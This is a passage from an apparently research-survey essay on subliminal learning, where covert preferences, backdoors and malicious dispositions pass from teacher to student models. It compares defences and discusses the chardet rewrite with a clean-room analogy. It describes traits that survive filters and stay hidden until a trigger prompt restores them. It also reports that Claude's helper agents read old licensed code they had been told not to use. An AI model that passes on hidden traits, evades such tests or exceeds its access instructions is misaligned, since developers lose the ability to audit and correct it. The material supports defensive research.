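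Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that covert preferences could cross model families through ordinary text and survive eleven defences that inspected or altered the data. But the text may have contained hints of the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of meaning in it, which people and judge models can often identify. When Feng and colleagues used a newer model to filter similar data, students named the preferred subject about half as often, in a test with one training run per setting.

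Number lists may transmit traits through links specific to one model, while ordinary text may carry faint meanings that any model can pick up. If so, changing the base model would protect mainly against signals in number lists, and a better filter would protect mainly against traces in ordinary text.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Traits do not always transfer, even when teacher and student share a base model. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for wolves at higher ranks. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 showed almost none at any rank. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. If so, a developer could prevent it by fine-tuning every weight, without changing the base model.

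Feng and colleagues dispute this because the earlier study used the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate, so the earlier study barely trained its low-rank students. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased, with no initial rise. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

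Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference once there was enough data. The transfer was strong for cats with 500,000 different lists, and a student trained on a million lists from a teacher that preferred owls expressed that preference in 86% of answers. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. Students memorised 10,000 lists within a few passes, and after 40 passes those trained with high-rank LoRA still showed a weaker preference than students trained for two passes on 25,800 different lists.

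The researchers think a student with few restrictions can fit a small dataset by memorising it. A restricted student, or one with too many examples to memorise, has to learn a simpler change that accounts for all of them, and a preference for cats may be such a change. An experiment at rank 128 with 10,000 lists supports this view, as a suitable penalty on large weight changes during training raised the share of answers naming cats from 0% to 78%. The restriction therefore seems to matter more than LoRA itself.

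These results show that transfer can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary development. For each rank, the researchers reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the learning rate at which the model best predicted new number lists, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank, while those for cats and dolphins still did.

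Preferences for frogs and rabbits never passed to Qwen students in the experiments by Blank and colleagues, but with tuning, both passed strongly at rank 1 within a narrow range of learning rates. A preference for leopards still did not pass reliably.

Other evidence counts against the artefact claim. *Subliminal Steering* reports transfer without LoRA when a vector, rather than a prompt, gave the teacher its preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer in a small Pythia model under full fine-tuning with plain SGD. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents independently saw transfer rise and fall with LoRA rank. They also found that high-rank LoRA passed on a preference for cats better when it changed only the earlier layers. This result held for all five traits in follow-up tests. The paper leaves open how rank, layers, learning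 rate and data together affect transfer.

Full fine-tuning may still offer some protection against more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. Qwen students trained on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning and saw no transfer at any learning rate, although the student imitated the teacher's probabilities as well as the LoRA students did. Full fine-tuning passed on about half as much improvement in letter counting as LoRA did. Feng and colleagues did not test whether much more data would change either result, as it had for animal preferences.

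Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer in GPT models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and less consistent transfer in open models. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT results depended on LoRA. For the same reason, a customer of such a service could not rely on full fine-tuning as a safeguard.

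### Dependence on the prompt

A student may also acquire a trait and show it only under certain prompts. When a user gives Qwen no system prompt, its software supplies a default one, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Nief and colleagues used this prompt when training students on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the students named wolves in 50.4% of test answers under the default prompt and 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

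Even the small remaining difference may have little to do with the teacher, because the empty prompt itself probably makes Qwen slightly more likely to name wolves. With an empty prompt, students named wolves 10.7% to 13.1% of the time at every rank from 2 to 256. Students that had trained with a ChatGPT prompt did so at nearly the same rates when tested with an empty one.

No prompt prevented every trait from transferring. Students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers, but cats in at most 1.3%. With Qwen's own prompt, the highest rate for cats was 39.0%. Transfer also did not require the training and test prompts to match exactly. At rank 64, moving the Qwen sentence from the system prompt to the start of the user's message raised the rate for owls from 21.4% to 52.4%.

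Changing the prompt hides the preference but doesn't remove it, because the student's weights stay the same. The preference returns when the original prompt is restored, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. A developer who tested the wolf students only with an empty prompt could conclude that they had not inherited the preference, then release them with the default prompt, under which half their answers would name wolves.

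### What a different base model has blocked

The strongest evidence that a different base model can block transfer completely is a letter-counting skill that did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron. Nemotron could learn the skill, but the Nemotron student scored the same as its control. This result covers only one skill and one pair of models. When animal preferences are passed on through number lists, a different base model usually weakens the transfer a great deal, but a small part can still get through with enough data. A different base model is a much less dependable protection when the student learns from ordinary text or from the teacher's full probabilities. Students that share the teacher's pretrained base have almost no protection.

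The evidence is weakest for the traits that would matter most. The results for the implanted behaviours cannot separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. Dubiński and colleagues tested the French backdoor and the tendency to cheat at chess only in students that shared the teacher's base model, so we don't know whether a different base model would have stopped either from transferring.

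## What reduces the transfer, and at what cost?

A student that was never trained on a suspect teacher's data would inherit none of the teacher's traits, but it would also miss out on the teacher's skills. Judging a defence therefore requires measuring both how much of the trait still reaches the student and how much of the skill the student keeps.

Prasanna and colleagues measured how much several defences reduced the transfer, and their drawbacks, in their experiment with a Llama student and an animal-loving Qwen teacher. They had in mind a developer who trusts a weaker model (here Llama) but not a stronger one (Qwen), and wants to pass the stronger model's skills to the weaker one. Qwen was better at mathematics than Llama. About 60% of Qwen's 16,000 answers were replies to chat requests, which carried most of the preference for the animal, and 40% were solutions to olympiad problems,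 which carried the mathematical skill. The researchers had already filtered out answers that hinted at the animal, so the first row of the table shows how much of the preference reached the student despite the filter.

| Training data | Student names the teacher's animal | Student solves new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered answers, otherwise unmodified | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
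| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers paraphrased | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 answers, each repeated 16 times | 2% | about the same as unmodified |

The figures are averages over the three animals.

### Rewriting the data

Llama paraphrased the teacher's answers before training on them. This weakened the preference because it replaced much of the teacher's wording with Llama's own. But a student also learns skills from the teacher's choices. For example, if the teacher tries a small case before attempting a general proof, a paraphrase that drops the small case still reaches the same answer, but a student can no longer learn from it to try small cases first.

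Accuracy fell most when Llama paraphrased whole answers, probably in large part because it often made long solutions much shorter. The researchers therefore tried splitting each answer into chunks of about 1,400 characters and having Llama paraphrase them one at a time. This lowered the preference by 23 points and accuracy by 4 points. Paraphrasing whole answers lowered the preference by only 6 points more, but lowered accuracy by another 20 points.

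Paraphrasing only the prompts removed about a third of the preference without any loss, since the teacher's solutions stayed intact. The reason it helped is less clear, because the student still trained on every word the teacher wrote. Part of the signal may depend on how an answer fits the exact wording of its prompt.

Other experiments with paraphrased prompts have had conflicting results. Prasanna and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues found the method effective for number lists. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version with mathematics problems. They kept the problems unchanged and varied only the instructions after them, using 5,184 wordings from GPT-5. Students still acquired the preference in many cases.

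A paraphrase can also carry a trait if the biased teacher writes it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love an animal, then told it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for preserving the meaning and that contained no words related to the animal.

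Students then trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases, and control students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control students did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls could have been due to chance.

The same researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Its students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control, although a second judge found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. Blank and colleagues also passed on a preference for tigers through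 paraphrases, using Llama-3.1-8B and a stricter filter.

These experiments do not contradict the results in the table, because the biased model did the rewriting and so still chose every word. The experiments show that filtering out texts whose meaning has changed can fail to remove the trait. To use paraphrasing as a defence, a developer needs a rewriter that does not have the trait. Even that may not be enough, since the covert preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied in ordinary text could survive paraphrasing.

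### Fewer examples and trusted examples

Repetition gave the best result in the table. Prasanna and colleagues kept training fixed at 16,000 presentations and varied the number of distinct answers. One student saw 16,000 answers once each, another saw 8,000 twice, and so on down to 1,000 answers sixteen times. The preference rose throughout training with one, two or four passes, but rose and then declined with eight or sixteen. Accuracy was highest with four passes, so it did not fall steadily with repetition.

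The researchers suggest that a student that sees the same answers many times can memorise their wording, and so has less need to learn the general tendency behind them. This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, in which a penalty on large weight changes made memorising harder and brought the preference back. A developer who combined repetition with such a penalty might lose the protection that repetition gives.

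Repetition requires no knowledge of the trait, so it is an attractive option when the trait is unknown. It also appeared to reduce the transfer of the more complex implanted behaviours, but the researchers have not established why it works or whether it would stop misalignment. Repetition may sacrifice more of the skill when the skill is a large body of knowledge, because 1,000 examples cannot contain much of it.

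Mixing in trusted data was less successful. The researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the Qwen teacher's answers with answers from the original Llama model, which had not been told to love an animal. As that share rose, the student acquired less of the preference but also less of the skill. Schrodi and colleagues had reduced transfer by mixing data from teachers with different biases, but this approach would require several teachers of similar strength with unrelated biases, which few developers are likely to have.

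### Inoculation prompting

Another defence leaves the teacher's answers unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. If each training example begins with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learns to write in capitals, but it answers in English once the prompt is removed.

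The prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so the model has less reason to change its general behaviour. The argument is exact in one case. Suppose that teacher and student are the same model and that the training prompt is the teacher's own instruction. The average first training step then follows

Σᵣ P(r | trait prompt, p) ∇ log P(r | trait prompt, p) = ∇ Σᵣ P(r | trait prompt, p) = ∇1 = 0

where r runs over all possible responses to the request p. Under that prompt the student already predicts the teacher's responses perfectly, so on average it has nothing to learn. In the mathematics experiment the teacher is a different and stronger model. A prompt about owls can explain its fondness for owls but not its skill, so the student can still learn the mathematics.

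Tan and colleagues tested the method on number lists from a GPT-4.1 teacher that loved owls. The original model named owls about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a student trained normally. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that told the student to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. It is hard to explain why the hateful prompt worked if the student learns affection for owls. The researchers suspect that the student mainly learns to give the word "owl" more prominence.

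Prasanna and colleagues trained students under six prompts, including meaningless Latin, a general love of animals, a love of Hedwig (Harry Potter's owl), the word "owl" three times, and a love of owls. Here too, the more specifically the prompt identified the animal, the less of the preference passed to the student. None of the prompts made much difference to the gain in mathematics. The method may offer little protection against a trait that the developer cannot name.

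A broad description of the unwanted trait can sometimes be enough. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets that make a model broadly misaligned, including one of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models trained on insecure code still learned to write it. However, "You are evil" had much less effect than prompts containing "malicious". The datasets displayed the narrow behaviour openly, so the experiments did not test whether the method blocks misalignment that passes covertly.

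The same researchers planted a backdoor by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. They largely prevented the backdoor, without identifying the trigger, by using a prompt that said the assistant is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective, so a defender must still suspect a backdoor to use this method.

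Inoculation mostly hides a trait rather than removing it. The models inoculated against misalignment almost never gave misaligned answers by default, but they did under prompts such as "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought some of the misalignment back. A developer who tests an inoculated student only under its normal prompt could miss a trait that is still there.

### Liminal training

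A developer can also restrict how far the student moves from its original behaviour. Yanagisawa and colleagues call their version liminal training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = usual loss + λ(t) KL(original model ‖ student)

The researchers calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the training text, after smoothing both models' probabilities. With three passes through the data, the weight λ(t) is 1 during the first pass and 1.5(1 − t) afterwards, where t is the fraction of training completed, so it falls steadily to 0 by the end. The student must therefore stay close to the original model at first and becomes free to learn later.

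The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Each student's teacher was the same model with a system prompt that gave it a preference for an animal. The teacher wrote either number lists or step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points. Preference is the probability that an answer begins with the animal's name, averaged over all of training.

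| Training | Preference, number lists | Preference, reasoning traces | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher, ordinary training | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased teacher, ordinary training | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Gemma accounts for about 80% of the preference gained from reasoning traces, and liminal training reduced its gain from 13.32 points to 4.14, so a good deal of the preference still transferred. Gemma's mathematics improved slightly under the penalty, while Llama gained 27.5 points instead of 34.8.

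The average loss in performance may not be as small in ordinary distillation. The teacher and student were the same model, so the teacher had no extra mathematical knowledge to pass on. The gain probably came from practising the required format and from training only on solutions with correct answers. A penalty for moving away from the original model could reduce performance more when the student has to learn a new skill.

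A second experiment used a different teacher and tested when the penalty should apply. GPT-4.1 nano solved math problems in French, and a small Qwen student trained on its solutions. The researchers then asked the student questions in English and measured how often it answered in French. They averaged this rate over training, as they did the preference in the previous table.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
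|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Liminal training kept about three quarters of the gain in mathematics, and applying the penalty only during the first pass kept about nine tenths. A penalty on the last pass came too late because the student had already begun to answer in French. Unlike the animal preferences, the French was plainly visible in the training data.

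The researchers also tried two simpler measures. Freezing the student's early layers only partly reduced the transfer, and the student got worse at mathematics as they froze more layers. Stopping training when the student no longer improved did not prevent the transfer.

Defenders can use liminal training without knowing what the trait is, but the original model must be free of it, because the penalty preserves whatever that model already does. The researchers also wanted to test misalignment, but could not reliably make it pass covertly between their models.

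### Corridor regularisation

A developer who knows which trait to fear can restrict only the changes related to it. Liu and colleagues built such a method on their account of how a student drifts towards a trait. They first ask the original model a fixed set of questions under a trait prompt and under neutral prompts, and record the log-probabilities of fixed answers. From these they calculate weights w that separate the two kinds of prompt. During training they check the student every five steps:

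drift = w · (ℓ_student − ℓ_original)

loss = usual loss + λ[max(0, drift − h)² + max(0, −h − drift)²]

Here each ℓ is a model's list of log-probabilities for the fixed answers, and h sets how much drift goes unpenalized. If h is 0.1, a drift of 0.05 adds nothing to the loss, while a drift of 0.6 adds 0.25λ. The researchers set h based on how much the original model's answers vary between questions.

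Corridor regularisation also reduced the transfer of covert misalignment. A Qwen teacher with a malicious system prompt wrote number lists, and students trained on them in the ordinary way gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. Corridor regularisation reduced this to 6.45%, though the result varied considerably between runs. It also reduced a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and one for whales from 48.1% to 0.3%. When one teacher had both an owl preference and a malicious disposition, using two corridors at once reduced malicious answers from 43.11% to zero and the owl preference from 21.28% to 1.70%.

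Reported accuracy fell by close to zero for Qwen and by about 4 points for Llama on animal preferences. But accuracy here measures how exactly the student reproduces the number lists it trained on, which is not a useful skill, so a student with lower accuracy may have lost nothing of value. The same objection applies to the comparison with a constant Kullback–Leibler penalty, which at a weight of 5 lowered malicious answers to 3.57% and accuracy by 12.3 points. These results therefore cannot be compared directly with the mathematics scores in the other experiments.

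The comparison gives some reason to doubt that liminal training would stop misalignment. A constant penalty with a weight of 1, the highest weight liminal training used, lowered malicious answers only from 29.55% to 20.06%. The models, data and schedules differed, so the two experiments may not be comparable.

It is also unclear how specific the corridor is to the trait. In one control, Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels when calculating the weights, so the corridor no longer accurately tracked the owl preference. Students named owls 2.55% of the time, nearly as rarely as with the correct corridor (2.03%) and far less often than with ordinary training (15.43%). A corridor in a random direction unrelated to the owl measure reduced the rate only to 13.02%. The shuffled version used the same questions as the correct one, so constraining the student's answers to those questions may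 be enough to suppress the behaviour, even if the direction is partly wrong.

### Removing what several updates share

If a developer doesn't know the trait, it may still be possible to find it in the weights. Egan and colleagues start from the idea that a teacher with a trait passes it on in much the same way whatever it writes, whereas different tasks use different skills. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on m datasets from one teacher. If Δⱼ is the change in weights from dataset j, the estimated trait direction is

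û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ = (1/m) Σⱼ Δⱼ and S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

Δ̄ is the average change, and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill. The average change is 1 along the trait and 6 along the skill, so it points mostly at the skill. But the variance is 0.02 along the trait and about 10.7 along the skill. Applying S⁻¹ here divides each average by its variance, which gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely at the trait.

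To suppress the trait, the researchers subtract part of the student's change Δ along this direction:

new weights = original weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

At α = 0 the student is unchanged, and at α = 1 the whole component along û is removed. The experiments used ten kinds of data from Qwen teachers with animal preferences, including number lists, lists of names, reasoning and news summaries. Each test estimated the direction from nine tasks and corrected a student trained on the tenth. In every task where performance was measured, some α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance. For the list tasks, performance meant only how often the student followed the required format, while for the two reasoning tasks it meant correct answers.

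The method can also reveal the trait to a developer who doesn't know what it is. When the researchers increased α to between about 5 and 8, far more than the correction needs, the model began to mention the animal even when asked about something else, such as the capital of France. The developer could then build a test for the animal, which is needed to choose the α that removes the trait.

The method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no unwanted trait. The most consistent change could be a harmless style or a skill that every dataset uses. The method can also miss an unwanted trait, because one that passes strongly through one kind of data and weakly through others would look more like a skill. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less dangerous because students do not inherit it reliably, but a student trained mainly on the data that carries it still could.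 They leave open whether the method works for backdoors.

Inoculation prompting requires knowledge of the trait, but repetition and liminal training do not, contrary to Egan and colleagues' statement that all earlier defences do.

### What the defender must know

The methods need different things beforehand, and most of the evidence for them comes from animal preferences.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on misalignment? |
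|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Signs of the trait that a reader or judge can recognise | Yes, and it still passed through filtered number lists |
| Paraphrasing | A rewriter without the trait | No, animal preferences only |
| Repeating fewer examples | Nothing about the trait | No, animal preferences and some implanted behaviours |
| Mixing in trusted data | A source of data without the trait | No, animal preferences only |
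| Inoculation prompting | A close description of the trait | Only where the data displayed bad behaviour |
| Liminal training | An original model without the trait | No, animal preferences and answers in French |
| Corridor regularisation | The trait, with questions and answers that reveal it | Yes, malicious answers passed through number lists |
| Removing the shared change | Varied datasets from one teacher, and later a test for the trait | No, animal preferences only |

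Corridor regularisation is the only method here that has reduced covert misalignment, and it requires the defender to know what to look for. Even a defender who correctly names the teacher's trait may choose too narrow a target. Zhao and Zhong found that training on a teacher's data can also make related traits more likely, so a corridor built for emerald might not stop a preference for green from growing. A prompt that names only emerald could have the same weakness.

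Researchers use animal preferences partly because misaligned teachers are hard to use in experiments. Prasanna and colleagues tried to make teachers broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them, but this damaged their mathematical ability so much that they had little skill left to pass on. As a result, the experiment could not measure how much a defence reduces the transfer of skill.

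## Where does the clean-room comparison hold or fail?

Several of the defences tested so far require the developer to know which trait to look for. A clean room avoids this problem, since Phoenix did not have to guess which of IBM's routines its programmer might copy when the programmer received none of them. A developer worried about unknown traits would want the same protection, but distillation is only partly like a clean room.

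| Clean room | Nearest equivalent in distillation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Program under study | Teacher | The teacher also writes what the student receives |
| Specification | Training data | The data is in the teacher's own words |
| Lawyer's review | Data filter | A trait can pass through data that looks innocent to every reader |
| Unexposed team | Student | The student may share the teacher's base model |
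| Paper trail | Data records | Records can name the model that wrote the data, but not the traits it passed on |

### The missing first team

Phoenix's engineers wrote the specification of IBM's BIOS and left out most of IBM's choices. Distillation normally has no equivalent of these engineers, because the teacher is both the model being studied and the source of what the student learns from.

Besides describing what to do, a teacher model's solution to a mathematics problem contains the teacher's own method, wording and order of steps, most of which a copyright lawyer would class as expression. Training a student model on it is like giving the second team in a clean-room project pages of the original program to imitate.

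The legal idea of merger suggests that this matters least when a problem has one correct answer and the format leaves no freedom. A teacher with a preference for owls must then write the same text as one without it, so the text cannot carry the preference. By contrast, a teacher that chooses ten three-digit numbers has more than 10²⁹ possible lists.

A developer can fill the role of the missing first team by having a trusted model rewrite the teacher's answers. In the experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, this weakened the animal preference but also made the student somewhat worse at mathematics. Phoenix faced less of this trade-off because engineers can state fairly completely what a BIOS must do. Nobody can write down everything that goes into solving olympiad problems, which is one reason to train on a teacher's examples.

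Giving the student less information can also help. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of a numerical task, then had it extend short lists of words. After removing anything that contained digits or words from the task's prompt, they had 250,000 lists and 10,000 answers to general requests. The skill passed to a student that learned from the teacher's token probabilities, but not to one that learned from the text alone. Withholding the probabilities is easy, but it is not enough for simpler traits such as animal preferences, which often pass through text.

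### What a reviewer can recognise

A lawyer reviewing a specification can easily recognise a pasted routine because it looks like code. But a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls looks like any other, so a reviewer can read every example carefully and still approve the dataset.

Reading the examples one at a time is part of the problem. Suppose each list is 1.01 times as likely to come from an owl-loving teacher as from a neutral one. The same kind of ratio measures how strongly a similarity between two programs suggests copying. A single list with this ratio is almost worthless as evidence, but the ratios for 10,000 independent lists multiply to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³.

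Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness, a proposed safeguard for copyright, has a similar weakness. The safeguard requires that no answer from a model be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from a "safe" model that never saw the protected work. If k is small, a single answer is unlikely to copy the work. But for any k above zero, Cohen constructs a model that meets this condition relative to a safe model that outputs pure random noise, yet still leaks its training data. Each answer reveals very little, but a user who asks enough questions can combine the answers to recover the entire training set.

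A reviewer could also test the dataset as a whole, which may reveal a trait that no reader can see in any single example. One such test is the prompt search by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, which usually recovered the right animal from number lists but needs access to a model like the teacher.

### Is the student unexposed?

Phoenix chose a programmer who had never worked with Intel processors. A student that shares its teacher's base model seems to be the opposite, since it also shares a set of internal links between cats and apparently unrelated choices. But if the teacher acquired its preference for cats after the two models separated, the student has never been exposed to that preference.

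If two programmers grew up using a private code in which 362 means "cat", a lawyer could approve a specification containing the number 362 and the second programmer would still get the message. Keeping the second programmer away from the original program would not prevent this. The law does not treat two engineers' shared schooling as access to each other's code, so a clean room for models would need an extra rule that the teacher and student have as little in common as possible.

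A student from another model family comes closer to meeting this rule, but its different weights do not separate it completely from the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that preferences for trees and colours, like those for animals, passed between different models. The student's pretraining text may also include the teacher's earlier outputs. If the trait was present in a base model that both share, separating them later will not keep it out of the student.

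### Chardet: a model as the clean team

In March 2026, a dispute over chardet, a widely used Python library that detects a text's character encoding, raised the question of whether a language model can serve as the clean team. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's detector, and released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, released version 7.0.0 in early March under the more permissive MIT licence, after Anthropic's model Claude had rewritten the library from scratch in five days. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard explains that the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library and that the old design had become too slow.

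Blanchard wrote a list of requirements and used Claude to turn it into a design. Claude then wrote the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to use any code under the LGPL or the related GPL. Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code and so had not worked in a clean room. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Blanchard agreed the usual separation "did not exist here". But Blanchard argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from the old, and that he could show his code did not by measuring the code itself.

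Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting. The highest similarity between 7.0.0 and the previous version was about 1.3%, whereas most earlier pairs of consecutive versions scored above 80%. The three matching passages were import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag had matched to unrelated code.

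Low similarity can be misleading. In Blanchard's own figures, average similarity also fell to 3.3% between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, because Blanchard had added a lot of new code for training chardet's language models. The detection code had not changed, but this was evident only from the maximum similarity, which was 80%. Corbet (2026) adds in *The relicensing of chardet* that a model could translate chardet into another programming language, such as Lisp. The translation would score very low, but most people would still say that it derived from the original.

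Blanchard therefore also compared the designs. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping a running score, while version 7 passes the text through twelve successive stages that eliminate encodings. Encoding detectors from Google, IBM and the Firefox browser use many of the same techniques as version 7, which Blanchard takes as a sign that the techniques follow from the problem. Judge Gray used Davidian's microcode in the same way in NEC v. Intel. The other detectors are not fully independent points of comparison, because IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

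Claude was a poor stand-in for a programmer who had never seen the original code. Blanchard asked it to describe the old library without searching the web or opening any files. It reproduced most of the design, including how the old detectors classified bytes and broke ties between encodings. It also omitted several detectors, got one formula wrong, and invented names for parts that have none in the code. These errors suggest Claude could not recite the source code reliably, but a human programmer who remembered this much would not have qualified for the second team at Phoenix.

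Claude also opened some of the old files during the rewrite. Blanchard's first reply to Pilgrim had described an empty repository with no access to the old source. His later account, based on complete session transcripts, lists every time old code reached the model. On the first day, he twice refused to let one of Claude's helper agents explore the old repository. He then directed Claude to several files that he had largely written himself. Two days after Claude finished the detection code, its helper agents fetched another old file without being asked and read all 567 lines to check how some settings behaved.

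The transcripts are a better record than any human clean room could produce, since no programmer leaves a complete log of what they read. They also show that an instruction is a weak barrier, because Claude's agents looked at the old code although Blanchard had told Claude not to. The transcripts cannot show what Claude learned from chardet in training, or how much this influenced the new code.

### The legal debate over chardet

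Several lawyers and licensing experts doubt that the rewrite infringed, even though Blanchard and Claude both knew the original. Beasley (2026) raised the question on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a version of Linux. Richard Fontana of Red Hat, who helped write the current LGPL, replied that he was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work. He said elsewhere that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression surviving from the earlier versions. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Meeker says Fontana is probably right on copyright.

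Fontana had more doubts about the MIT licence, because code written almost entirely by a model may not be subject to copyright. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which comes close to placing the code in the public domain.

Meeker also suggests that a model can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the one who implements it. This is hard to accept for chardet, since the model could recall much of the original. The essay *You never actually own a project* compares the arrangement to a room with a one-way mirror, through which the implementer can see the code it is supposed to avoid. It also objects that the new library deliberately keeps the old one's function names and arguments, and that courts have not settled how far copyright protects such interfaces. Blanchard cites Google v. Oracle, where the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying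 of 11,500 lines of Java interface declarations was fair use.

The law firm Reed Smith leaves open whether a model that saw public code in training can qualify as a clean team, and whether low similarity would make up for the exposure. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whose views Blanchard reports, would ask whether the new program keeps the old one's functional architecture. If the architecture is genuinely new, Jun accepts that the licence change could be legal.

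Prior exposure may matter more if a model has memorised the original. According to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office considers that a model's weights can contain copies of memorised works, even if nobody can perceive them directly. But the regulatory news service MLex reports that American judges still expect copyright owners to make a plausible case for substantial similarity when they sue over a model's outputs. So Pilgrim could probably prove access and still lose, as Intel did.

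The dispute has no reported ruling or settlement as of early December 2026. Bradley Kuhn said he was leading a Software Freedom Conservancy analysis of the case and that it would take a long time. He advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

Blanchard's best argument relies on comparing source code, and a developer of language models cannot easily make the same argument. Anyone can compare the two versions of chardet, so a court could set aside the doubts about Claude's training and examine the result, as the appeals court did with Altai's rewritten program. A student's weights do not reveal its traits in this way. The developer has to test the student's behaviour, and the tests can miss a trait that appears only under a certain prompt. Because the developer can learn less from the finished model, how it was made matters more.

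### Copying and behaviour

Independent creation is a defence in a copyright case, but it does not make a model safe. A student that gives dangerous advice is just as dangerous whether it learned to do so from its teacher or in its own later training. Patent law is a closer match in this respect because it does not excuse independent invention.

Distillation also differs from clean-room work because students copy much from their teachers that nobody objects to, including the skills that justify the training. Blocking all copying would address copyright concerns but defeat the purpose of distillation.

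Preventing inheritance is still worthwhile even if the student could acquire the same trait in other ways. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of inheriting a dangerous trait and, independently, a 2% chance of developing it in its own training. Its total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%. If separation prevented nine out of ten inheritances, the chance of inheriting the trait would fall to 1% and the total risk to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. Developers would still have to test their students, but fewer students would have the trait.

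Knowing the origin of a trait also helps a developer fix it. If a control student from a neutral teacher shows the same fault, replacing the teacher will not help. If only the suspect teacher's students show it, the developer knows which data to withdraw. The clean-room comparison holds best here, because Davidian's microcode served as the same kind of control.

### How much proof is enough?

A copyright owner in a civil case must show that copying is more likely than not, so a defendant whose clean room left a 30% chance of copying should win. Few people would release a powerful model with a 30% chance of hidden misalignment. Even a small risk adds up with repetition. If each of twenty student models had an independent 5% chance of inheriting a serious unwanted trait, the chance that at least one inherited it would be about 64%.

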